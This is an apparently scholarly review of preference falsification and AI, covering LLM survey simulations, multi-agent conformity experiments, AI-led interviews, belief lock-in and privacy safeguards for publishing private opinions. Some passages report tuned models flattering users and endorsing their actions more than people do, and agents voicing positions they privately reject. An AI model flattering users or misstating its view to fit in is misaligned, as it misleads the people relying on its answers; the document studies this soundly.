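A model that had learned people's public preferences would match their answers to an ordinary survey. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three tuned models answer ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. Each model answered as 5,441 invented people, whose age, race, party and other traits followed the proportions in the real sample. On average, the invented people gave the more socially acceptable answer more often than the real respondents did. With GPT-4.1-mini, for example, they chose higher government spending on health insurance about 20 percentage points more often.

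The real respondents were answering directly, so some of them may already have shifted their answers towards the acceptable one. If so, the models were even further from private opinion. But on every question that had an acceptable side, the acceptable answer was also the more left-wing one, so a left-leaning model would produce much the same result. Two questions divided left and right only weakly, which makes them cleaner tests. GPT-4.1-mini leaned clearly towards the acceptable answer on the one about drug addiction and slightly away from it on the one about gender roles.

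Surveys that disguise their purpose get closer to people's private opinions. In a *factorial survey*, people judge short descriptions in which several details vary at random, so it is hard to tell which detail interests the researcher. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave four such surveys to eleven models and to about 500 people per survey. In one, respondents imagined they were landlords and rated how likely they would be to invite an applicant to view a property. On a five-point scale, people rated trans women 0.21 points lower than otherwise identical men who were not trans. None of the six tuned models rated trans women lower. The disguise is imperfect because a respondent who notices the word "trans" can still adjust her rating.

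Nobody seems to have compared a model's predictions with both direct and concealed human answers to the same question. A researcher could do this fairly easily by asking a model what share of a country would tell a pollster that they supported the government, and what share really did. If the model gave the direct survey's figure both times, it would have learned the public answer and nothing about how it differs from the private one. The list experiment used to collect the concealed answers would need a placebo to measure artificial deflation. Its results would also have to be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model might repeat a published estimate.

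### Pretraining, tuning or the test

Comparing *base models*, which have had only the first stage of training, with tuned versions of the same models should help show where the lean comes from. Unlike Salecha and colleagues, Weeber and colleagues made this comparison. The table gives the effect on the landlord's rating when the applicant is a trans woman. For people, it was −0.21.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
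|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | −0.18 | +0.05 |
| Llama 8B | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Qwen 14B | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 8B | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.17 | +0.15 |

Weeber and colleagues suggest that explicit mentions of a marginalised group trigger respectable behaviour that models learned in tuning. The larger Llama model fits this explanation well, since its result was close to the human one before tuning and on the other side of zero afterwards. The other models fit less well, as Mistral already favoured trans women before tuning and Qwen 8B favoured them less after it. Base models often failed to give a usable rating, so their figures rest on fewer answers.

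The same models also answered questions for which the accompanying text gives too little information, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. When the tuned models guessed, they usually favoured the stereotype, which suggests that their favouring of marginalised applicants was partly superficial. The paper reports that base models were more biased on this test, but its overall scores for the unanswerable questions show this only for the two Qwen pairs. Mistral and the smaller Llama chose stereotypes more often after tuning, and the larger Llama's score did not change.

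None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on ratings, which is only one part of tuning. Even a clear difference between base and tuned models would not show that annotators had falsified their preferences, because a developer who deliberately trains a model to treat trans applicants fairly would get the same result. Feedback training can also make models flatter their users, but that means pleasing one person rather than the public. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that models endorse users' actions more often than people do.

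Models seem to learn more about people's opinions than they express. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang estimated the opinions of 22 demographic groups from models' internal activity instead of the models' answers. These estimates matched people's answers 52 to 66 per cent better than the models' own output did. So part of the distortion arises when a model turns what it has learned into an answer. But those people may also have adjusted their answers for an audience, in which case the models' internal knowledge is partly knowledge of public preferences.

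When Chapala and colleagues promised models that nobody would judge their answers, GPT-4.1-mini's answers moved further from people's, and those of the two Llama models did not reliably improve. This is some evidence against the idea that models fear judgement as people do. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of what "you" think, helped GPT-4.1-mini and the smaller Llama but not the larger one. Overall, the evidence suggests that models learn which answers suit which kinds of question, and that tuning strengthens this tendency in some models. It does not show how much of the tendency comes from insincere feedback.

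### Simulated groups

Other researchers have studied groups of *agents*, here meaning copies of a language model that each have a name or role and some instructions. Several studies test the *spiral of silence*, a theory that the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann published in 1974. It holds that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes the majority look larger than it is and leads more people to fall silent.

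In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 100 agents rate a film one after another on a scale from 1 to 10. When agents had different personalities and saw the average of the earlier ratings, early disagreement gave way to a growing majority. Ratings stayed diverse when agents had different personalities but didn't see the average, and stayed close to where they started when agents saw the average but had no assigned personalities.

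The instructions required a number and no other text, so no agent could stay silent. The researchers also recorded no separate private opinion. They had chosen films too recent for the models to have read about, so the average rating was useful evidence of a film's quality. An agent that moved towards it may have been more like Lohmann's marchers, who learned from the crowd, than Kuran's, who felt safer in it.

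*Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated agents' private opinions from their public statements. In its simulated town hall meeting about compulsory solar panels, each agent regularly updated a private record of its opinion, how hostile the room seemed and how risky it would be to speak. The agent then indicated whether it wanted to speak, and the program let one agent speak at a time. On a measure of social pressure from 0 to 1, each rise of 0.1 cut the odds that an agent wanted to speak by about three quarters. Agents that perceived more conflict between the discussion and their own opinion were more likely to want to speak.

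These results concern whether agents speak, not whether they misstate their opinions, so they bear more on self-censorship than on preference falsification. Yang and colleagues warn that the private records are not validated measures of human psychology. The same model generated both an agent's estimate of the risk and its decision whether to speak, and the model's training data probably included many descriptions of people who keep quiet when they feel outnumbered. The link between estimate and decision may only show that the model can continue such a story consistently.

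### A majority that conforms

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) is the closest simulation of pluralistic ignorance. It uses eight models and 100 scenarios, such as a neighbourhood association that wants to phase out petrol leaf blowers. In each scenario, YS gives 16 of the 20 agents a private belief against the proposal, tells them that others seem to favour it, and gives them the goal of fitting in. The other four sincerely support it. After two rounds of discussion, a new message raises serious concerns and asks whether anyone else shares them, and two more rounds follow. YS counts a cascade if open opposition rises by more than 30 percentage points.

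| Model | Dissenters who conformed | Same, without the two prompts to conform | Scenarios with a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64 per cent | 53 per cent | 14 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79 per cent | 89 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Qwen3 235B | 82 per cent | 69 per cent | 26 per cent |
| GPT-4o | 87 per cent | 66 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 per cent | 70 per cent | 6 per cent |
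| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 per cent | 84 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 per cent | 52 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94 per cent | 92 per cent | 0 per cent |

The agents may have conformed because YS told them to. The third column partly answers this objection by giving results without the statement that others were in favour or the goal of fitting in. Average conformity fell only from 85 to 72 per cent, and DeepSeek's agents conformed more. YS concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction and not from the instructions.

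That conclusion is too strong, because other cues remained. Each scenario still described who had endorsed the proposal, in a passage written to make dissent socially risky. The leaf blower scenario, for example, included a warning that opponents could seem not to care about the environment. The instructions also put each agent's opinion under the heading "your private belief", which suggests keeping it private. A stricter control would remove that heading and the warnings, and measure how many agents still went along.

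The conformity figures also include agents that said nothing false. A program scored each statement by looking for words such as "oppose" or "reasonable", and YS counted neutral statements as conformity. An agent that asked a question about costs could therefore count as conforming, although in Kuran's terms it would at most have censored itself. People who checked 100 of GPT-4o-mini's scenarios agreed with the program 82 per cent of the time and found a higher rate of conformity, 70 per cent compared with the program's 58. The keywords therefore probably didn't inflate that model's figure, but the check covered no other model and didn't separate neutral statements from false ones.

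Stronger pressure made little difference to how often the agents conformed, and the choice of model mattered far more. Conformity averaged 88 per cent where a few peers had casually mentioned a norm, and it did not rise steadily with the authority behind the norm. If the agents were weighing honesty against reputation, stronger pressure should have produced more conformity, as it did among Duffy and Lafky's students. Pressure may have made little difference partly because even the mildest scenarios described dissent as having bad consequences.

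After the discussion, YS also asked agents from three models to estimate privately what percentage of the group opposed the proposal. The true figure was 80 per cent, and the average guesses were 66 for GPT-4o-mini, 49 for GPT-4o and 42 for Kimi. These underestimates resemble the errors in human surveys, but the standard instructions had already told the agents that others seemed supportive. The results for Kimi also contain a mistake. The paper reports that only 0.1 per cent of Kimi's agents guessed below half, which is impossible if the average was 42.

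### Why simulated cascades are rare

YS tried two stronger messages on four of the models. In one, the dissenter said they had spoken privately to several people who agreed. In the other, the dissenter reported an anonymous poll in which 80 per cent opposed the norm.

| Message from the dissenter | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi-K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns only | 14 per cent | 48 per cent | 9 per cent | 0 per cent |
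| Several others agree | 10 per cent | 64 per cent | 47 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Poll result | 8 per cent | 25 per cent | 36 per cent | 0 per cent |

The hint produced more cascades than the poll in every model that showed any cascades, though the difference is small for GPT-4o-mini. In Andreoni and colleagues' laboratory game, a poll tipped five of six groups. But those players took part in the poll themselves, while these agents were only told about a poll by one member. The agents' instructions also still said that everyone else seemed to be in favour.

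YS infers that simulations make norms look more stable than they are in human societies, where a single dissenter can start a cascade. It had no matched human group to support this. The historical examples, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall, are famous because cascades happened, and nobody counted the lone dissenters whom everyone ignored. None of Andreoni and colleagues' six baseline groups of players abandoned the norm.

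The design may also have made cascades unlikely. Cascades in Kuran's and Granovetter's models depend on differences between people's thresholds. YS gave the agents different names but not different personalities, and all the agents in a group were copies of one model. Sixteen dissenters with nearly the same threshold will tend to stay silent together or speak up together. When opposition jumped, the scoring could not show whether agents had encouraged one another or each responded to the first dissenter.

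Giving simulated agents personalities would not necessarily make them behave like a real group. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, found that simulated survey samples under-represent minority opinions, and a cascade may depend on the people who hold them. The agents also have no jobs or friends to lose, and the researcher writes their private beliefs. Simulations with twenty copies of a model are therefore weak evidence of how twenty colleagues would behave, even if researchers run many scenarios.

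Such simulations are better evidence about the models than about people. Kimi's agents hardly ever voiced an objection their instructions had given them, while GPT-4o's often did once another agent had spoken up. These results would be useful to a company that lets several agents discuss a decision. To learn about people, researchers could have agents play a game like Andreoni and colleagues', with the same payoffs and group sizes, and, before any human plays the game, publish predictions of which groups will tip.

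## AI interviews and the possibility of preference cascades

Language models now interview people, who, unlike simulated agents, may have hidden opinions to reveal. If people told an AI what they would not tell one another, and someone published the totals, a preference cascade could follow. Models could also have the opposite effect if they repeated the public position to people who privately reject it, making support for that position look stronger.

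Pollsters have run confidential surveys for decades, so AI mainly makes the work cheaper. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) report in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* that the AI in their study cost less than one cent per interview. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) offer free software in *Conversations at Scale* that can run thousands of interviews within hours. A union or an employer could use such tools to find out what the staff of one hospital privately think, and ask again a month later.

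### Comfort and candour

A week before the 2024 French legislative election, Geiecke and Jaravel used an AI interviewer to ask 422 voters about their political views. Some said they preferred an AI interviewer to a human one, often because they felt it did not judge them. In another study, 466 Americans discussed what gave their lives meaning, and the interviews drew more than twice as many words as ordinary text boxes. Sociologists who read AI-led interviews on several topics rated them about as good as those an average human expert could have conducted by online chat. None of these results measures candour, because a voter can feel at ease and write at length without admitting whom she supports.

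Comfort ratings can also come from an unrepresentative group. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) tested a system built by a company that employed three of them. In the second round, 70 members of an American survey panel answered the phone. Twenty-nine hung up during the introduction, which told them they were speaking to an AI, and 30 finished the interview. Human interviewers later phoned people who had answered at least one question, and most of those they reached said they felt at least as comfortable with the AI as with a person. This follow-up had only 24 respondents and left out everyone who had hung up during the introduction. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) treats its own comfort ratings as evidence that people accept the method, not that their answers are accurate.

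*Digital confessions*, an experiment with 286 people published in *Interacting with Computers*, compared disclosure to a chatbot with disclosure to a human. People rated their disclosures as equally intimate with either partner. They feared judgement less with the chatbot but trusted the human more, and these effects may have offset each other. Only perceived anonymity directly affected how intimate their disclosures were. This fits the idea that observability matters more than whether the listener is a machine, although people who speak openly about personal matters such as divorce may still misstate their political views.

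Other comparisons have produced mixed results. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people disclosed more to a chatbot when they believed it was a person. *MimiTalk* (2025), however, reports that people were franker in AI-led interviews about subjects such as academic integrity. Perhaps people open up more to a human when they want sympathy, but prefer an AI when they are admitting something a person might disapprove of.

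*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them for subjects such as money and sexuality, where people may want to impress a human interviewer. But an ordinary web form also removes the human interviewer, so researchers would need to compare the AI with a form as well as with a person to find out whether the AI itself helps. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compared AI-led text chats with chats led by trained people who were not expert interviewers. It warns that participants, who knew whether their interviewer was an AI or a person, may have treated the AI version more like a survey.

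People can also reveal identifying details unnecessarily. For *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, including whether they had hidden it. Many gave names, employers and places that the researchers did not need. The paper calls this oversharing, but the study had no human interviewers for comparison, so it cannot show that people tell machines more. A respondent who names her employer is not being more candid about her opinions, but she does make any candid opinion in the same transcript more dangerous to her.

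Reduced pressure may also make people less thorough. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 15 students talked to a voice bot and then discussed the experience with a researcher. They described less social pressure but also shallower answers. The bot asked for an example or more detail in only 21 of its 428 turns. The students' trust depended partly on how much was at stake and on what they inferred about the organiser from the use of a bot. An employee might likewise wonder why her company was using a bot to ask about morale.

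An interviewer can also misrepresent people who are being candid. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that the research organisation NORC ran with 1,800 Americans. In one condition, a chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked the respondent whether the category was correct. When it categorised people's reasons for their view of the economy, they confirmed its choice 96 per cent of the time, but human coders agreed with it only 67 per cent of the time. Respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5 per cent of the time, while the coders used it for 10 to 40 per cent of answers, depending on the question. People seem to have said yes to be agreeable. They had little to hide, because the questions were about everyday matters such as jobs and news sources.

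A secret ballot would allow a better test of candour. The day after a union votes on a strike, researchers could randomly assign members to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or an anonymous form, and ask how they voted. Comparing each group's answers with the official result would show which method came closest to the truth, without the result revealing any individual's vote. The researchers would have to allow for members who refused to take part, misremembered their vote or wanted to have been on the winning side.

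### Interviews that change the answer

Even a candid interview may change the opinion it records. Austin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,243 American adults to five versions of a survey about immigration and tariffs. Some people only chose an answer on a seven-point scale. Others chose an answer and then explained it, either by answering one written question ("Why do you hold this position on this issue?") or by talking with an AI told to ask at most three follow-up questions. Later in the survey, all of these people answered the original questions again. The table compares those who explained their answers with those who did not.

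| Difference from people who gave no explanation | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, after the AI interview | +13 points | +8 points |
| Changed their answer, after the written question | +6 points | +3 points |
| Average move away from the middle, after the AI interview | 0.064 | 0.045 |
| Average move away from the middle, after the written question | 0.057 | 0.024 |

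The moves away from the middle are small. A figure of 0.064 would result if about six more people in every hundred shifted one step outwards. The two figures for the written question could be due to chance, but they are close enough to the others that the AI may have had no special effect. People may have become slightly more extreme because they had to give reasons.

Another group talked to the AI before choosing an answer. Their support for letting undocumented migrants stay legally was 0.35 points higher than other people's, but their answers on tariffs did not differ. If the conversation had revealed hidden hostility to migrants, support would have fallen. The rise could mean that people had thought about the question more carefully, or that they wanted to look reasonable after explaining themselves. Austin and colleagues say that researchers have no clear way to decide which answer is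 the "true" attitude.

Kuran's definition of a private preference does not settle this either, because people under no pressure might give one answer immediately and another after ten minutes' thought. An organisation that interviewed its staff every month could slowly harden the opinions it was trying to track. It would be safer to record a quick answer first and publish it separately from the considered one.

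### From private answers to open dissent

AI interviews could set off a preference cascade only if people answered candidly, believed the published results, and knew that others had seen them. Enough people would also have to be close to speaking out, and the authorities would have to be unable or unwilling to stop them.

Whether people believe a survey's total depends on who answered. Suppose 21 of the 30 people who completed Leybzon and colleagues' second survey, or 70 per cent, had opposed some policy. Another 40 people picked up the phone but didn't complete the survey, so opposition among all 70 could be anywhere from 30 to 87 per cent. A sceptical reader would also ask who paid for the survey. The men in the Saudi experiment had good reason to trust their figure, because they had just answered the question themselves in the same room as the others.

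The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that ceremonies and widely watched broadcasts help people coordinate because each audience member knows that the others are watching. Survey results would therefore become common knowledge if they were shown on a screen at a staff meeting, but not if each employee read them alone in an email.

Some AI-assisted deliberation tools do something similar on a small scale. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *Science* in 2024, takes the written opinions of a small group and drafts statements that the group might endorse. The members rank the drafts, criticise the winner and then rank revised versions. They all end up with the same statement, and they know that the others contributed to it. But the experiments were about finding common ground between people who could speak freely. If colleagues feared their manager,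 they might write safe opinions at the first step, and the tool would then find common ground among their public preferences.

People's thresholds for speaking depend on how many others they expect to dissent openly, so publishing the total who privately disagree moves people to speak only if it changes that expectation. Suppose 70 per cent of a hospital's staff privately oppose a rule, and many of them would say so if they expected at least a fifth of the staff to do the same. If they think a quarter of the opponents will speak up once the figure is published, they expect open opposition of 17.5 per cent and stay silent. If they think 30 per cent of the opponents will, they expect 21 per cent and start to speak. The survey that produced the 70 per cent figure would not have measured this expectation unless staff were also asked about it.

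A government can block a cascade at any stage by banning the survey, suppressing the result or punishing the first people to act on it. It could also use the transcripts to find those people in advance. In a small organisation, concession may be more common than repression. A manager who learns that 70 per cent of the staff oppose a rule may quietly drop it, so the rule changes without anyone dissenting in public.

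The evidence for these steps comes from separate settings. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, players abandoned a norm after a poll, but only small sums were at stake and no AI was involved. The Saudi men changed their behaviour after learning their neighbours' views, while news of a high turnout led some Hong Kong students to stay home. The AI interview experiments compare ways of asking questions and do not follow a whole community after it learns its own answers. A protest that follows an AI survey might have happened anyway, so to attribute a real cascade to the survey, researchers would need communities for comparison, private answers from before the release, and a record of who saw the result and when.

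### When models strengthen the public position

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that models and their users can reinforce each other's beliefs until alternatives disappear. People express beliefs, a model learns them and repeats them to other people, and the next model learns from what those people then say. The danger comes from double counting, because a user treats the model's answer as independent evidence for her opinion when the model learned it partly from people like her.

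Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 human users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes her own noisy observations and also consults the AI, which pools what the users believe. A person's confidence at each step is the confidence justified by her own observations plus the AI's confidence multiplied by λ₂, her trust in the AI. The AI adds up the users' confidence, multiplied by λ₁, its trust in them. Confidence that travels from the users to the AI and back is therefore multiplied by:

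(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is below 1, the echo fades and the users' observations eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while genuine evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so chance errors in the earliest observations become permanent. With 100 users and both trust levels at 0.08, the number is 0.64, and about 1 per cent of the original echo remains after ten round trips. With both at 0.12, the number is 1.44, and the echo grows to 38 times its original size over the same ten trips. In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, beliefs approached the truth when the number was 0.9 and settled on a false value in every run when it was 1.1.

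A large population does not automatically exceed the limit, since people tend to give each member of a large group less weight. Qiu and colleagues also point out that fact-checking, and skills that models acquire without copying people, counteract the feedback loop. The users in their model never talk to one another and never realise that the AI learned from them. A user who did realise this could discount the AI's answer, which would weaken the loop.

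They also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model. These agents consulted a supposed expert, which was another copy of the same model, about opinions taken from an internet debating forum. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. The instructions specified how much the agents should trust the expert, and the agents received no outside evidence, so the simulation mostly illustrates the mathematics.

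Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured their diversity on a scale from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. They looked especially at concepts involving morality, politics or religion. The trend in the diversity of these concepts turned downwards on each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one.

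The other results are mixed. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for other influences, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage. A narrower range of concepts does not necessarily mean a narrower range of opinions, because two people who ask about abortion from opposite sides may count as raising the same concept.

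In Qiu and colleagues' account, users sincerely believe what they tell the model. With preference falsification, the loop could start from something that few people believe. Suppose 60 per cent of a country privately favour a reform but only half of them say so. A model that learned from what people say would present support as a minority view. Users who relied on it to judge public opinion would become more cautious about voicing support, and the next model would learn from text that understated support even further. At first, a secret ballot could still reveal the private majority. Over a generation that majority might disappear, as in Kuran's account of children who hear only praise for an institution.

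The tests in which tuned models gave more acceptable answers than people did are consistent with the first step of this loop. WildChat cannot be used to test the later steps because it does not record what users held back. Models' tendency to flatter could work against the loop. A dissenter whose chatbot keeps telling her that her view is reasonable may overestimate how many people share it, and so speak up sooner.

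### Stored conversations and invented majorities

People may also start to hide their opinions from AI. Qiu and colleagues used a cheap model to pick out the value-laden concepts from more than five million in WildChat. A company or police force with access to users' accounts could use a similar method to list people who had confided an unpopular opinion. In 2023 the Pew Research Center found that large majorities of Americans familiar with AI worried about personal information being used in ways that would make people uncomfortable. If users came to think of their chats as public, they would lose a place to try out opinions they could not voice elsewhere.

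Those who control the records might still learn a good deal from what people reveal unintentionally. A government could then know how unpopular it was while its citizens still believed that most of their neighbours supported it. In Kuran's account, the revolutions of 1989 surprised both rulers and citizens, but a ruler with better information than the public could make concessions or arrests before anyone else knew that change was possible.

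A fabricated majority would be hard to disprove. If a campaign group announces that 70 per cent of nurses secretly oppose a vaccine rule, and hardly any nurses say so publicly, the group can reply that nurses are afraid to speak. Their silence is equally consistent with a true claim and a false one. The figure could also be wrong by accident. A chatbot might have asked leading questions, or respondents might have agreed with summaries that did not quite match their views, as in the NORC experiment. Some answers might not come from people at all. Li and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their interview to discourage participants from submitting AI-written text.

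A false total can change behaviour in the same way as a true one. If nurses believe the figure, the boldest opponents of the rule will speak up, and some supporters may start to hide their view. The group could then point to the new public opinion as proof that it had been right.

### Safeguards for publishing private opinion

The first protection is to remove whatever identifies a respondent, which people do poorly without help. After their interviews, some of Li and colleagues' participants could edit the transcript freely, while others used a tool that highlighted identifying details and suggested vaguer wording. The tool cut such details by 41.2 per cent, but free editing slightly increased them because some people added new information. Even with the tool, the people who had revealed the most, about 13 identifying details each, removed only around a third of them. Every participant who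 could edit agreed to give the researchers the unedited transcript.

It would therefore be safer for software on the respondent's own device to remove identifying details before anyone else receives the text. But the organiser would then find it harder to notice that one person had answered several times, and could not ask respondents afterwards what they meant. Vaguer wording also loses information. Replacing the name of a nurse's ward with "a hospital" protects her better, but the problem she describes may exist only on that ward.

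Totals can expose people too. If 12 of a team's 20 members oppose a rule in May, and 11 of 19 do in June after one person has left, colleagues who see both totals will guess what that person thought. A unanimous result reveals everyone's answer. Organisers can refuse to publish figures for groups below a minimum size, but people often care most about the views of the small groups they belong to. A minimum of 100 would have prevented the researchers in Riyadh from telling the men in each session of about 30 what the others thought.

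Adding random noise to the count is more flexible. In a standard method called *differential privacy*, the organiser chooses a number ε and adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε people. One person's answer can then change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.5, that factor is about 1.6 and the noise typically changes the count by about three people. That hardly affects a total for 1,000 employees, but it amounts to 14 percentage points in a team of 20. Repeated surveys weaken the protection, because someone can compare their results. After twelve monthly releases about the same people, the maximum factor rises from 1.6 to about 400.

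Releasing results in stages would let an organiser stop if the first readers suffered reprisals. The organiser might start with a few randomly chosen branches of a union and compare them with the rest. But early results leak, and a manager who sees them a week before the staff do has time to pressure likely dissenters. Members of the first branches cannot assume that anyone elsewhere has seen the figures, so a staged release produces less common knowledge. An organiser who fears a sudden confrontation might want this, while one who thinks dissenters are safer when many speak out together would prefer to tell everyone at once.

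Another option is to promise in advance to publish a result only if opposition exceeds some threshold, such as half. This keeps both a small minority and its opponents from learning how small it is. But if nothing is published, people who know the rule can infer that opposition didn't exceed the threshold.

An independent auditor could check that the respondents were real, read the instructions given to the AI interviewer, and have people code a sample of the answers without seeing how the AI coded them. The auditor could also ask a second sample the same question by another method, such as an anonymous form, and publish both results along with the number of people who refused to take part. The auditor would need access to the transcripts, which would give a hacker or a court one more place to look for them. Deleting the transcripts after the audit would reduce that risk, but then nobody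 could re-examine a result if it were later disputed.

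## Whether private preferences are the right target for AI

Even if a developer could find out exactly what people privately want, with no risk to anyone who answered, it would still have to decide whether to train a model on those preferences.

Landlords in two hypothetical towns are training an AI system to choose tenants. In the first town, landlords customarily turn away applicants from an ethnic minority. Most would privately prefer to treat everyone alike, but they follow the custom because their neighbours would shun them if they didn't. In the second town, the custom is to treat applicants equally. Most landlords there would privately prefer to turn the minority away, but they also comply because they fear being shunned.

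| What the system learns | Town with a discriminatory custom | Town with an egalitarian custom |
|---|---|---|
| Private preferences | Treats applicants equally | Turns the minority away |
| Public preferences | Turns the minority away | Treats applicants equally |

Many people would reject one of the two results in each row. Yet the landlords in both towns are falsifying their preferences in Kuran's sense, and the gap between private and public answers could be the same size in both. The first town resembles the familiar version of the fraternity study, and the second resembles the experiment in which Americans gave more readily to an anti-immigration group when nobody could trace the gift. The important difference is that one custom wrongs the applicants and the other protects them, and measuring the gap cannot reveal this.

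### The case for private preferences

People lose some self-respect when they pretend to hold preferences they don't have, as Kuran's theory allows. A model trained on the slogans Czechoslovak greengrocers put in their windows would keep recommending those slogans, even though hardly any greengrocer cared about them.

Pretence also makes stated preferences a worse guide to welfare. Li describes a tradition in economics that treats satisfying people's preferences as a proxy for making them better off. But satisfying a preference that someone only pretends to have does them little good. The friends who all claimed to want to see a film would have had a better evening with an assistant that knew none of them wanted to see it.

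People also often use AI in private. A woman who publicly accepts her church's teaching might ask a chatbot for the best arguments against it, and an answer written to please her congregation would not help her.

Unlike the landlords' choice, her question mainly affects her. In *The Market and the Forum*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1986) accepts that consumers should get what they want when their options differ only in how they affect the consumer. Political choices affect other people, who can legitimately object if those choices rest on spiteful or otherwise defective preferences. By that reasoning, neither town's landlords should have the last word, because the applicants are the ones who end up without a home.

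The line is hard to draw because almost everything a person does affects someone else. If the woman loses her faith, she may stop taking her children to church. But a developer could still reasonably give private preferences much more weight when recommending a book than when choosing a tenant.

### Leaving some preferences out of the count

The philosopher Robert Goodin (1995) argues in *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, that a society can sometimes refuse to count a preference at all. He contrasts this with the usual protection, rights, which work as an *output filter*. Society counts the majority's wish to persecute a minority, but the law forbids the result. An *input filter* keeps the wish out of the count.

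Goodin prefers input filters partly because officials who weigh a degrading wish disrespect the people it concerns, even if they never act on the wish. A wish that is counted can also influence the choice among the options the law permits.

The second problem could easily arise in AI training. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on all the landlords' ratings and then blocks any answer that rejects an applicant for being from the minority. The reward model has still learned that landlords dislike minority applicants, so it might give a high score to an answer that asks these applicants for six extra documents. Leaving the prejudiced ratings out of the training data would avoid this, if the developer could identify them.

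Goodin wants to justify such filters by more than his own morals, so he looks for reasons in people's other preferences. For example, a man may dislike foreigners and wish he didn't. People may agree to stop meddling in one another's lives as long as everyone else does the same. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt may have plans that all depend on staying alive. Goodin also borrows an argument from the economist John Harsanyi, who thought we care about satisfying other people's preferences out of sympathy, and that sympathy cannot oblige anyone to help a sadist cause suffering.

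These reasons apply to some landlords better than others. A landlord who is ashamed of his prejudice would want the system to ignore it, but one who is proud of it and would accept the same treatment from others would not. Only the argument from sympathy applies to the proud landlord, and it already depends on a moral view about which desires deserve help. Goodin accepts that some laundering of preferences may need ideals from outside people's preferences.

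### Speaking as a member of a group

People also launder their own preferences when they decide things together. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because community values came to matter more to them as the discussion went on. He also cites evidence that American voters reward governments for the state of the national economy rather than for improvements in their own finances. He thinks people have several sets of preferences and use the ones that suit the occasion.

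*Social identity theory*, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, holds that people define themselves partly as members of groups. A union representative who would personally accept a pay offer, for example, may sincerely reject it on behalf of her members. If she would take the same position without any prospect of reward or punishment, she isn't falsifying a preference. She has one preference as an employee and another as a representative, so a developer who asks for her private view also needs to tell her which role to answer in.

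Her sincerity does not guarantee that she represents the group well, as the hardline spokesmen in the prison studies show.

### When hypocrisy improves behaviour

Public debate may improve even the arguments of people who care only about themselves. Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* explains what Elster calls "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Selfish speakers who want to persuade others have to defend their proposals in terms that apply to everyone. For example, small parties that would win more seats under proportional elections ask for them in the name of democracy. Demands that nobody can defend this way become awkward to make.

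*The Market and the Forum* discusses a stronger claim, that people who keep praising the common good eventually come to care about it. Elster is sympathetic, but he doubts that the new preferences are really people's own if they change their minds only to relieve the discomfort of saying one thing and wanting another.

But the audience may want something worse than the speaker does. *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster, 1995) gives the example of the French Assembly of 1789. Its radicals insisted on roll-call votes, which allowed spectators to identify their opponents and circulate lists of names in Paris. Many members spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear, which did much to defeat proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto. Likewise, in the town with the discriminatory custom, a landlord who wanted to be fair would have to invent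 public-spirited reasons for turning people away.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. The delegates who drafted the American constitution in 1787 met in private so that they could change their minds without embarrassment. They did, but they also struck a bargain between the slave states and the trading states. Elster therefore recommends combining closed committees with public sessions, as Italy did when it wrote its constitution in 1946 and 1947. Damele describes how Amintore Fanfani, a leading Christian Democrat, first signed a motion to keep political programmes out of the text, then partly accepted the Communist leader's view that they belonged there. Damele thinks Fanfani could hardly have changed his position in the public assembly.

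A developer could try something similar by collecting anonymous ratings and then asking the same people to defend, in front of others, the rule their ratings imply. If nobody will defend the rule, the developer would still have to judge whether it is shameful or a decent rule that people are afraid to support.

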